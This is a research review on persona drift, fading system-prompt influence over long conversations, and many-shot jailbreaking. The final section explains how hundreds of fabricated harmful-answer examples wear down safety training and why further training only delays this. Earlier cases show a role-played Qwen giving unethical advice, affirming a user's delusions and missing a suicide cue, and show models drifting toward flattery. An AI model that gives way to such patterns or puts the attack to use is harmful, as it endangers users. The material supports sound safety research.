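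They began with 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and oracle. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge removed replies that did not take on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one long list of numbers, or vector, per role. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

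*v* = *d* − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Here *d* is the vector for the default persona, and each *r* is the vector for a role that the model fully adopted. To place a new reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations into a vector *h* and compute the projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. A higher value means that the model's internal state is closer to its default persona than to the average of the other roles.

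Shifting a model's activations along the axis also changes its behavior. When the researchers gave Qwen the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After they shifted its activations away from the default, it introduced itself as "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer". Shifting activations toward the default made all three models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that assigned them a harmful character.

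### Therapy and philosophy, coding and writing

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions through conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Another model played the user, given a short biography and a topic to discuss. Each subject had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and the tested model had no system prompt.

All three models stayed close to their default persona throughout coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles, as in therapy, or pressed them on whether they were conscious. This pattern held regardless of which of three other models played the user.

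The researchers also asked how well the latest user message predicts the model's position on the axis. A numerical summary of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies tended to fall near the default after requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. They tended to fall far from it after messages that revealed emotional distress, asked for writing in a particular voice or demanded that the model describe its inner experience.

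A model's position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a steady buildup over the conversation. The analysis can't show how much the history adds, because the prediction used only that message, not the model's previous position. The user's messages also reflect the conversation so far, since someone who has spent an hour describing their loneliness is unlikely to switch to an unrelated topic in the next message.

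A change of subject can also return a model to its default persona. In one conversation, the opening message cast Qwen as a broker of insider information, and Qwen gave unethical advice whenever the user asked. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the default range. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated trials. Similarly, characters faded during everyday requests in *Persistent Personas?*.

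### Does distance from the default lead to harm?

To test this, Lu and colleagues built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions, such as one asking for ransomware strategies. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

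Correlations of that size mean position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful answers, and much still depends on which role the model has taken on. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Replies near the default end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The test used role prompts to move the model away from the default, so it doesn't measure what happens when a model drifts that far over a long conversation.

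The evidence linking this drift to harm comes from individual cases. In one, a user kept suggesting to Qwen that it was conscious, and the model's position fell as the conversation continued. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, the user described withdrawing from everyone else. Qwen promised to stay "forever" and missed a possible reference to suicide. The replies became more careful when the researchers replayed the same user messages with activation capping, which keeps the model's position within its usual range. This suggests that the drift contributed to the harm. But the researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

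None of the three models was among the most capable of its time or used extended reasoning before answering. The conversations were also short compared to a day's work with a coding agent.

### Drift in real coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied far longer interactions. The researchers collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, mostly for software engineering. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At chosen points, the researchers copied the context, asked the model a question in the copy, then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. Their main questions were about the model itself, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?"

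A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that first explained that the model has no personal preferences scored high, and one that simply declared a love of Python scored low. For comparison, the same model answered the same question after meaningless filler text with a matching length and turn structure. The measure of drift is the difference:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

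The researchers gave one Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns to 23 models. The drift gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of them. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.28 for GPT-5 and close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B. A small gap doesn't always mean a steady assistant manner. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 out of 3 even after filler, so its score had little room to fall.

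All of these models read a transcript that a Claude model produced, so some of the drift in other companies' models may be imitation of Claude's manner. The experiment doesn't show how those models would change over a long session of their own.

The results across all 57 sessions are less clear. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165. Scores from five judges from different model families differed even in the direction of the gap, with averages from −0.116 to 0.166. Their consensus was 0.037, or about 1 percent of the scale. The differences between models are more consistent, since every judge's scores placed Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models are not always steadier than older ones.

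Drift did not grow steadily with conversation length. In the session that all 23 models saw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear gap after one step (one message by the user or the agent). Haiku 4.5 had one by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 had none in 1,500 steps. Across the full collection, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had about the same effect as the real history. The kind of text in the context therefore seems to matter more than its amount or the events it records.

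Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03 points, which the researchers treat as equivalent to no change. This would be expected if the drift comes from the kind of text in the context, because the work after a compaction soon adds more of that kind of text.

### How much of the drift is style?

Much of the drift that Ding and colleagues measured was in how the models talked. In six models with clear drift, the average gap was 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?", 0.42 for questions about preferences, and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?" Simple factual questions showed no gap in 21 of 22 models. The models still correctly identified themselves and named the capital of France, but they talked about themselves more freely.

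The researchers also looked for practical effects by asking for a single computer command with no introduction or formatting and checking the replies with a program. All four Claude models tested in detail broke this instruction more often and wrote longer replies after a real session than after filler. The table compares these effects with the persona gap. The figures for broken instructions and reply length cover three sessions.

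| Model | Persona gap | Drop in compliance (percentage points) | Typical reply length relative to filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 53 | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20 | 6.8 to 8.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 38 | 5.5 to 8.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 18 | 7.1 to 10.1 times |

Persona drift probably does not explain these effects. Opus 4.1's replies grew the most in length although it had no persona gap, and Haiku 4.5's grew the least although it had the largest gap. A long coding session may change both a model's manner and its formatting without one causing the other.

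The practical damage was limited in other ways. In a test, Sonnet 4.6 still followed instructions that fixed the exact output, such as a one-word answer. A small test on new coding tasks found no consistent loss of ability. Ding and colleagues report that one short reminder restored the assistant manner. They caution against using their scores to rank models by safety.

Different methods may explain why Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions while *The Assistant Axis* found that coding kept models near the default. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask personal questions. Activation measurements may also miss changes that users can see. When Ding and colleagues shifted Qwen 3 32B's activations back toward the default after a long session, the judge's scores did not recover.

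### When models talk to each other

When models talk only to each other, no human brings them back to practical questions. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired two different models. The researchers turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its wording and meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that differences in manner would stand out.

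Debates between copies of the same model started out similar across models but ended in different regions for different models. Each model's end region behaved like an "attractor", a state toward which a system tends to move from different starting points. Selected debates ended in comparable regions when the researchers repeated them, and models still ended in different regions when neither side had a position to defend. The default persona may include a characteristic way of talking that appears only after many turns. Ko and Geiping cite an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with very few words.

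Different models usually drew closer together. On average, their final replies were 23.6 percent closer than the replies each had reached with its own copy. The researchers measured how far model A moved toward model B as

α = (*m* − *s*ₐ) · (*s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ) / ‖*s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ‖²

where *m* is A's final reply in the mixed debate, and *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the final replies that A and B reached with their own copies. A value of 0 means that A did not move toward B, and 1 means that it moved the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. All the models moved even further in directions that did not lead toward their partner, so a mixed debate is more than a blend of two personas.

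Some traits passed from one model to the other, much as the joyful tone did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. GPT-4o mini and two other models led their partners to flatter more. Several models' opinions moved toward neutral positions, while Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout.

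## Why does the influence of early instructions fade?

In most of the experiments so far, the instruction was still in the context word for word when the model stopped following it. Li and colleagues suspected that a model's attention to an early instruction weakens as the conversation grows. Attention is the part of the computation that combines information from different places in the context.

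### How a model weighs its context

Today's chatbots run on transformers, models that represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revise these vectors over many layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the newest token's vector.

A head first gives every token *j* in the context a score:

*s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

Here *q* is a vector computed from the newest token, *k*ⱼ is a vector computed from token *j*, and *d* is the length of both. The score is high when the two vectors match well. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

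*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₜ))

Finally, the head computes a third vector *v*ⱼ for each token and adds these up in proportion to the weights:

output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₜ*v*ₜ

The attention output becomes part of the newest token's vector, and after the last layer the model uses that vector to predict the next token. The attention weights always add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

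If the system prompt takes up the first *m* of *t* tokens, its share of a head's attention is

π(*t*) = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₘ

In the simplest case, an attention head weighs all tokens equally, so a system prompt of *m* tokens gets *m*/*t* of the attention weight in a context of *t* tokens. A 500-token system prompt then has 50 percent of the weight in a 1,000-token context and 2.5 percent in a 20,000-token one.

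### Attention drops between replies

Li and colleagues tracked π(*t*) through 12 conversations in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but was sharply lower when the next reply began, after the other party's message. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, the share would have shrunk a little with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

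Li and colleagues explain the fading geometrically. The vectors of a system prompt's tokens point in similar directions, so they lie within a narrow cone. Attention produces a weighted mixture of existing vectors, and a mixture of vectors inside a cone stays inside it. Li and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a simplified transformer keeps generating tokens within approximately the same cone, which would explain the plateau. The model doesn't generate the user's messages, so their vectors can point in any direction. They widen the cone, and the system prompt's directions then make up a smaller part of it.

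This explanation is only a sketch, since the simplified transformer has no normalization and no layers that process each token separately. The proof covers the range of directions in the context, but the link between that range and attention weights is intuitive rather than proven. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the theory guarantees that the cone fills the whole space after about 33,000 user tokens pointing in random directions, but the model can read only 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real user messages are not random.

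The measurement comes from a single attention head of the 7-billion-parameter model, whereas the main drift results come from the 70-billion-parameter model. It shows that attention to the prompt can fall during the kind of conversation in which models drift, but not that the fall causes the drift.

### Split-softmax as a test

If lost attention causes drift, then restoring it should reduce drift. Li and colleagues tried this with split-softmax, which changes the weights in every head while the model runs and needs no retraining:

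*w*′ⱼ = *w*ⱼ × π(*t*)ᵏ / π(*t*) for tokens in the system prompt

*w*′ⱼ = *w*ⱼ × (1 − π(*t*)ᵏ) / (1 − π(*t*)) for all other tokens

The system prompt's new share is π(*t*)ᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1 and lower values give a stronger boost. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent and a share of 64 percent becomes 80 percent, so the proportional increase is largest where the prompt has lost the most weight.

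The researchers compared it with two other methods on the 70-billion-parameter model. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods made the model follow its prompt better but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the researchers compared how well each one preserved the instruction for a given loss on MMLU.

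For a small loss, split-softmax did about as well as repeating the prompt and used no extra space in the context, and for a larger loss it did better. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round, but the benefit did not last through the conversation. Repeating the prompt was strongest in late rounds, and split-softmax was strongest in early ones.

These results support the attention hypothesis, since changing only the attention weights made the model follow its instructions better. They don't prove it, because extra weight on an instruction could help even if the model had begun to ignore it for some other reason. Split-softmax also did best in the early rounds, when there was the least lost attention to restore, which is some evidence against the hypothesis.

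### A large weight can have little effect

A head's output depends on the vectors *v*ⱼ as well as on the weights, so a token can have a large weight and contribute almost nothing. Many models put a lot of weight on the first token of the context, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink because it absorbs weight that isn't needed elsewhere. The system prompt is at the start of the context, so a sink there can make the prompt's share of the weight overstate its influence. According to *Attention Drift* (2026), each head in OpenAI's GPT-oss instead has a learned option to "attend to nothing", so π(*t*) doesn't mean quite the same thing in every model.

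An instruction can also influence later text without receiving direct attention. Suppose the furniture store's prompt tells the assistant to be formal, and its first reply is formal. Attention to that reply can keep later replies formal, even if the prompt itself receives no attention.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured influence more directly. Xiang gave each model two different prompts followed by the same text, then compared the model's internal vectors between the two runs at each point in that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. The experiment used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

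The difference shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^α, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. In a model that weighed all tokens equally and took information only directly from the prompt, α would approach 1. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At that rate, when the text after the prompt becomes ten times as long, the difference shrinks to 20 to 28 percent of its earlier size. The difference left by two unrelated prompts faded about as fast as the difference left by two prompts that varied by one word.

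Xiang also proved that in transformers of this kind, the prompt's direct effect on the next token must eventually vanish if the text in between is held fixed. The proof has little practical relevance because, for trained models, the bound becomes informative only at lengths far beyond any that Xiang measured.

In Pythia-160m, attention weights correctly predicted this fading only during a short phase early in training. Before that phase, most of the prompt's influence reached later layers through the tokens in between, and after it, attention sinks dominated the weights.

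The geometric account also fits poorly with one of Xiang's results, since it predicts that a prompt loses attention when the user writes but not when the model does. In a preliminary run, the prompt's trace faded at nearly the same rate whether a person or the model had written the text that followed. The two studies measured different quantities in different models, so this result casts doubt on the account but doesn't refute it.

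### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang then tested whether dilution, the shrinking of the prompt's share as text accumulates, causes the fading. The test adds a bonus to the score of each prompt token:

bonus = *s* × ln((*q* + 1) / *P*)

Here *q* is the position of the newest token, *P* is the length of the prompt and *s* sets the strength. Because softmax takes the exponential of each score, a bonus of ln(10) multiplies a token's weight by ten before the weights are rescaled. At full strength (*s* = 1), the bonus therefore grows just fast enough to offset the growing context.

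As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows α in the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, where a lower value means slower fading. It also shows the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

| Strength of bonus | α, bonus on prompt | Cost | α, bonus on control text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
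| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The bonus slowed the fading much more when it was applied to the prompt, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. This is stronger causal evidence than split-softmax provides, but it concerns a trace inside a small model that was not trained as a chatbot.

The evidence on behavior is weaker. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had a user ask in English for chapter after chapter of a story. Without a bonus, 78 percent of the conversations stayed in French for all eight turns. A bonus that grew with the length of the context raised this to 84 or 91 percent, depending on its strength, and a constant bonus of the same average size raised it to 84 or 88 percent. With 32 conversations per condition, none of these differences is statistically significant.

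If the constant bonus really works as well, then extra attention to an instruction helps whether or not it is tailored to the attention lost over time. That would weaken the inference from split-softmax too. In long single replies, extra attention also had the side effect of raising the share of outputs in which the model began to discuss the instruction itself, from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent.

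### Competing text matters more than length

Under softmax, how much an added token reduces a rule's share of attention depends on that token's score, which the simple calculation of *m*/*t* leaves out. Suppose one token carries the rule a head needs and has a score of 10, while 1,000 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The rule gets about 96 percent of the weight. Adding two more tokens with a score of 10 reduces its share to about 33 percent.

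*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that similar statements impaired recall more than neutral text did in five open-weight models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code at the end. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the statement, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time. When statements of the same form replaced the neutral text, its accuracy fell to 11–21 percent.

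Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time without such a statement and 25 to 52 percent of the time with at least one. Codes for other things lowered accuracy only slightly.

Liu also measured how much attention the correct statement received. This explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, compared with 2 to 8 percent for context length (on a logarithmic scale). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance held up until the statement's share of attention fell to about 35 percent, then dropped steeply. Competition and fading attention could therefore both be correct explanations, since competing text may lower performance by drawing attention away from the statement. But Liu did not change the attention weights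 to test whether performance would change too, so the evidence is only correlational.

Looking up a code is also simpler than obeying a rule. A long exchange about hinges doesn't conflict with the store's rule about email, but Dana's request to send photos to her insurer does. On this account, the model is most likely to break the rule when a request directly conflicts with it, and the length of the chat matters mainly because it allows more such requests to accumulate. Gamage's control with neutral padding and Ding and colleagues' comparison with filler text both support this account.

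Much larger and newer models also show evidence of competition. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues gave agents stored notes about a user's private life along with an unrelated professional task. In one case, the user liked to skim novels and the task was to merge a large product catalog. The researchers tested whether the agent would then choose a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

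Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, such notes pushed 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings toward a worse value, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral notes of similar length. The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce a strong effect, so these figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, the notes shifted the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction and drew attention away from the task text. The experiment did not vary conversation length, but it shows that text can draw a model's attention away from its task even when nobody meant it as an instruction.

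Distance alone may still do some harm. Du and colleagues hid filler text from a model's attention but kept the positional gap it created, and performance still fell. Liu repeated this and found that MMLU scores fell by 11 to 18 points. In the code-finding task, however, hiding the filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower the score. Liu concludes that hiding text creates a gap unlike anything in the model's training, so the method doesn't measure the effect of ordinary length. But 4,096 tokens of visible blank space lowered one model's MMLU score from 59 to 36 percent, so neutral length can do harm in some tasks.

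### Models that copy their own replies

The model's own replies also compete with the early instructions. Robinette and colleagues changed a model's compliance just by editing its earlier replies, so length can't explain the effect of those replies.

Xiang's work suggests that imitation can preserve a feature of the prompt even as attention to the prompt fades. After models had written freely for 512 tokens, a simple classifier that saw only a short stretch of the output could still identify the prompt's language, with 81 percent accuracy for Qwen and 84 percent for Pythia. It could no longer detect the prompt's details, wording or genre. Inside Pythia, however, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the trace of a one-word change. The language lasted because each new sentence followed others in the same language.

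The model can therefore keep following an instruction that shapes every reply, such as the one to open with the order number, even after it stops using the instruction directly. The rule against emailing outsiders leaves no visible pattern in the replies, because a reply that follows it looks like any other. This may be one reason some prohibitions fade faster than requirements, although it doesn't explain why other prohibitions held in Gamage's study.

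### Adapting to the user

The other party's messages also leave patterns in the context, and models in Li and colleagues' benchmark picked up their partner's trait from those messages. This can't be the whole cause of the drift, because models still drifted when the partner had no system prompt.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a feedback loop that could develop between a model and a human user. The model infers something about the user from each message, and the inference shapes its reply. The reply stays in the context and influences the next inference, and the user's reactions correct the model along the way. The assistant seems more and more understanding to the user, even as it relies increasingly on its own earlier guesses. The paper presents this loop as a conceptual framework, without experiments.

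A related tendency has some experimental support. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites work by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which a longer history with a user could make models more inclined to agree. Adaptation might explain why an assistant becomes warmer or more compliant over a long conversation, but it doesn't readily explain why a model starts using unrequested bullet points. Some of the change may also be a response to the latest message, as in *The Assistant Axis*.

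### Training on short exchanges

Li and colleagues think the problem ultimately comes from training models to continue text and give good single replies, then using them for open-ended conversations. They did not test this, but they found that the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, which had additional training on human feedback, gave the system prompt a larger share of attention than the version without that training. The share still declined over the conversation in the chat version.

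Xiang's results show that fading begins before chat training. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the prompt's influence faded gradually. In Pythia-160m, the faster fading seen in trained models appeared within roughly the first billion tokens of ordinary text. Short training conversations could still explain why chat training doesn't correct the problem.

Training on longer conversations seems to help. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) cut persona inconsistency by more than 55 percent by rewarding models for consistency over many turns. But a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. A better test of whether short training conversations cause drift would be to train one copy of a base model on short conversations and another on long ones, with the same total amount of text, and compare how they drift.

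### Holding on to a priority

People can keep a goal in mind and suppress a habit that conflicts with it, an ability psychologists call executive control. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) argue in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that transformers have no equivalent. They used the Stroop task, in which a person sees a color word printed in a different color, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink color while suppressing the habit of reading the word.

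PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that when color words appeared in mismatched ink, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the ink colors correctly in a list of five words, 57 percent in a list of ten and 15 percent in a list of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words and fell to 24 percent at 40. Both models date from 2024, but the researchers got similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. When word and ink matched, accuracy stayed high even in long lists, as Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports, and the models could read the words almost perfectly. They failed when the list was long and the instruction conflicted with a trained habit.

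This resembles Gamage's study, where the ban on bullet points weakened in a task suited to them. In one Stroop trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the test without being told but still got three of ten colors wrong. Zhu and Yuan found that models could usually recite the rule they had just broken. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) concludes that language models are better at holding information than at controlling how they use it.

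However, some of the Stroop failures may simply have been failures of vision. When the words match their ink colors, a model can get every color right by reading the words, so a high score on that list doesn't show that it can see the ink colors of forty separate words in an image. Digital Today also reports that GPT-5 solved the test almost perfectly with one particular method, which is evidence against a fixed limit on what such models can do. And the idea that models lack executive control describes the failure without identifying what happens inside the model. That lack could show itself as lost attention to the instruction.

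### What the evidence can and can't separate

Many of the results cited for one explanation fit the others equally well. All the explanations predict that compliance will fall as a conversation grows. Most also predict that a reminder will help, since a new copy of an instruction adds weight to it, counters competing text and interrupts a pattern of bad replies.

Some apparent fading may come from an instruction's ambiguous wording rather than its age. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) traces part of the drift in earlier tests of agents to an ambiguous system prompt. GPT-5 mini strayed from its goal with that prompt but kept to it consistently when the prompt stated the requirement explicitly.

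Other experiments remove an instruction unintentionally. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between earlier errors that interfere with later replies, useful text that gets lost among irrelevant text, and rules that lose influence when the topic changes. Its system keeps lasting instructions in a separate block at the start of the context and retrieves only earlier exchanges that resemble the current question. Without the block, the score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. But a rule such as "start every reply with the letter O" resembles almost no later question, so without the block the system would often have left it out of the context. The drop therefore shows the effect of removing the instruction, not of the model giving it less attention.

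The most informative experiments keep the length of the text constant and vary its content. Their results suggest that early instructions lose influence because of competing text and the model's own earlier replies, not simply because the context gets longer. Both causes could plausibly act through the model's attention, but the closest measurements of attention come from models with at most 3 billion parameters. To settle the question for a current chatbot, researchers would need to compare conversations of equal length but different content, adjust the model's attention to the instruction, and check whether its behavior changes as well as its internal state. This requires access to the model's weights, which only the developers have for most leading models.

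## How can many examples in the context override safety training?

Early instructions lose influence when other text competes with them. Safety training changes the model's weights rather than adding text to the context, so other text can't compete with it in the same way. But models also continue patterns in their context, and a long text can contain a pattern that safety training taught the model to avoid.

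*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed how strong this effect can be. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safety training, and a "shot" is an example in the context. The researchers gave models invented conversations in which an assistant answered one harmful question after another, followed by a new harmful question. The models still refused after a handful of examples but often answered after hundreds.

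Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The table gives the percentage of its replies that were harmful for each of four kinds of question.

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| 128 | 29 | 51 | 64 | 40 |
| 205 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 57 |

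The rates were still rising in the longest contexts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. About 128 examples were enough to make GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answer almost every time on yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

The examples did not have to be on the same topic as the final question. A mixture of examples from all the other topics got Claude to answer questions about deception, although examples about discrimination alone did not. When the examples were varied enough, the model seems to have picked up a general pattern that this assistant answers harmful questions.

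### The power law

Counting harmful replies reveals little when nearly every reply is a refusal. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful reply, which can rise a long way before any such reply appears. On average, it followed a power law:

−E[ln *P*] = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

*P* is the probability of the harmful reply after *n* examples, and E is the average over many questions. The left side is the average negative log-likelihood, which is 0 if the model is certain to give the harmful reply and grows as that reply becomes less likely. *C* sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the value falls as examples accumulate, and *K* is the part that remains no matter how many examples there are. When *K* is 0 and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with a slope set by α.

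Suppose *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0. After one example the value is 8, a probability of e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 percent. After 64 examples it is 1 (37 percent), and after 256 it is 0.5 (61 percent). Each fourfold increase in examples halves the value. If *K* were 3, the probability could never exceed about 5 percent.

### The same curves for harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form for harmless tasks. They tested Anthropic's base model for Claude 2.0, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, on six sets of questions about subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. The more solved questions the model had in its context, the more probability it assigned to the right answer to the next one.

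The similarity suggests that both effects come from in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful examples, as they often do from harmless ones, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, a developer may find it hard to remove one effect without damaging the other, because a model that ignores patterns in its context is also worse at learning a customer's labeling scheme from five examples.

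However, curves of the same shape can have different causes. The researchers also showed mathematically how such a curve could arise in a simplified model where one attention head averages the information from *n* examples. As *n* grows, random differences between the examples cancel out, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. They did not check whether this happens in a real chatbot.

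### Training raises the starting level

Anil and colleagues tracked how the curves changed with more safety training, both during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good sample replies, and during reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own replies and training reinforces those that score well. Both methods made harmful replies much less likely at the start, but neither changed the slope much, so each additional example still had about the same proportional effect.

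They then trained models on the attack itself, using conversations that contained up to ten harmful examples and ended in a harmless reply. In tests with up to 30 examples, the starting level had risen again and the slope was still about the same. They saw no significant change in *K* either.

The next table uses invented numbers to show why this distinction matters. The first column of probabilities repeats the earlier example. In the second, training has doubled *C*. In the third, training has left *C* unchanged but lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1.

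| Examples | Original model | Higher starting level | Flatter slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

The model with the higher starting level looks by far the safest in a single-turn test, but it needs only four times as many examples as the original to reach any given probability. The flatter slope has no effect at one example but a large effect at a thousand.

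A higher starting level may be enough if the context window is too short to hold the extra examples needed to overcome it. That was a better defense in early 2023, when windows held about 4,000 tokens, than it is with windows of a million. Anil and colleagues also found that combining the examples with some other jailbreaks made the attack work in shorter contexts. The kinds of training they tried delayed the effect without preventing it, though they don't rule out that other training could work.

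### In-context learning as updating beliefs

One explanation treats a model's behavior as a bet between two possibilities. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, suppose that a model starts with a low probability that it should play, say, a ruthless character, and that each example of ruthless behavior counts as evidence for that character. "Belief" here means only this probability. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

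ln(odds) = *b* + γ · *n*^(1−δ)

The odds compare the ruthless character with the normal one. Training sets the initial value *b*, which is negative when the ruthless character is unlikely. γ is the strength of the evidence, and δ makes later examples count for less than early ones. With *b* at −6, γ at 1 and δ at 0.5, the probability of a ruthless answer is 12 percent after 16 examples, 50 percent after 36 and 88 percent after 64.

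The halfway point comes when the evidence cancels the initial value:

*n*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−δ))

If more safety training lowers *b* from −6 to −8, this point moves from 36 examples to 64. The point never disappears as long as γ is positive, which would explain why training delayed the effect. The formula also implies that behavior can change abruptly, so a model that passes a test with 16 examples may fail badly with 64. According to Anil and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues proved more generally in 2023 that if models update in this way, a long enough prompt can produce any behavior they are capable of.

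Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five characters. They moved the halfway point by shifting the model's activations, which should add a constant to the log odds, as changing *b* would. The predicted and observed halfway points had a correlation of 0.97. However, answering these questions is much simpler than refusing to write a harmful reply, and all three models they tested were small.

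Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, applied the same idea to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. Their tests included examples of harmful replies. The training lowered the initial probability of unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the model still behaved unsafely. They interpret this to mean that the training changes how likely the model is to use a pattern but not what it has learned about the pattern.

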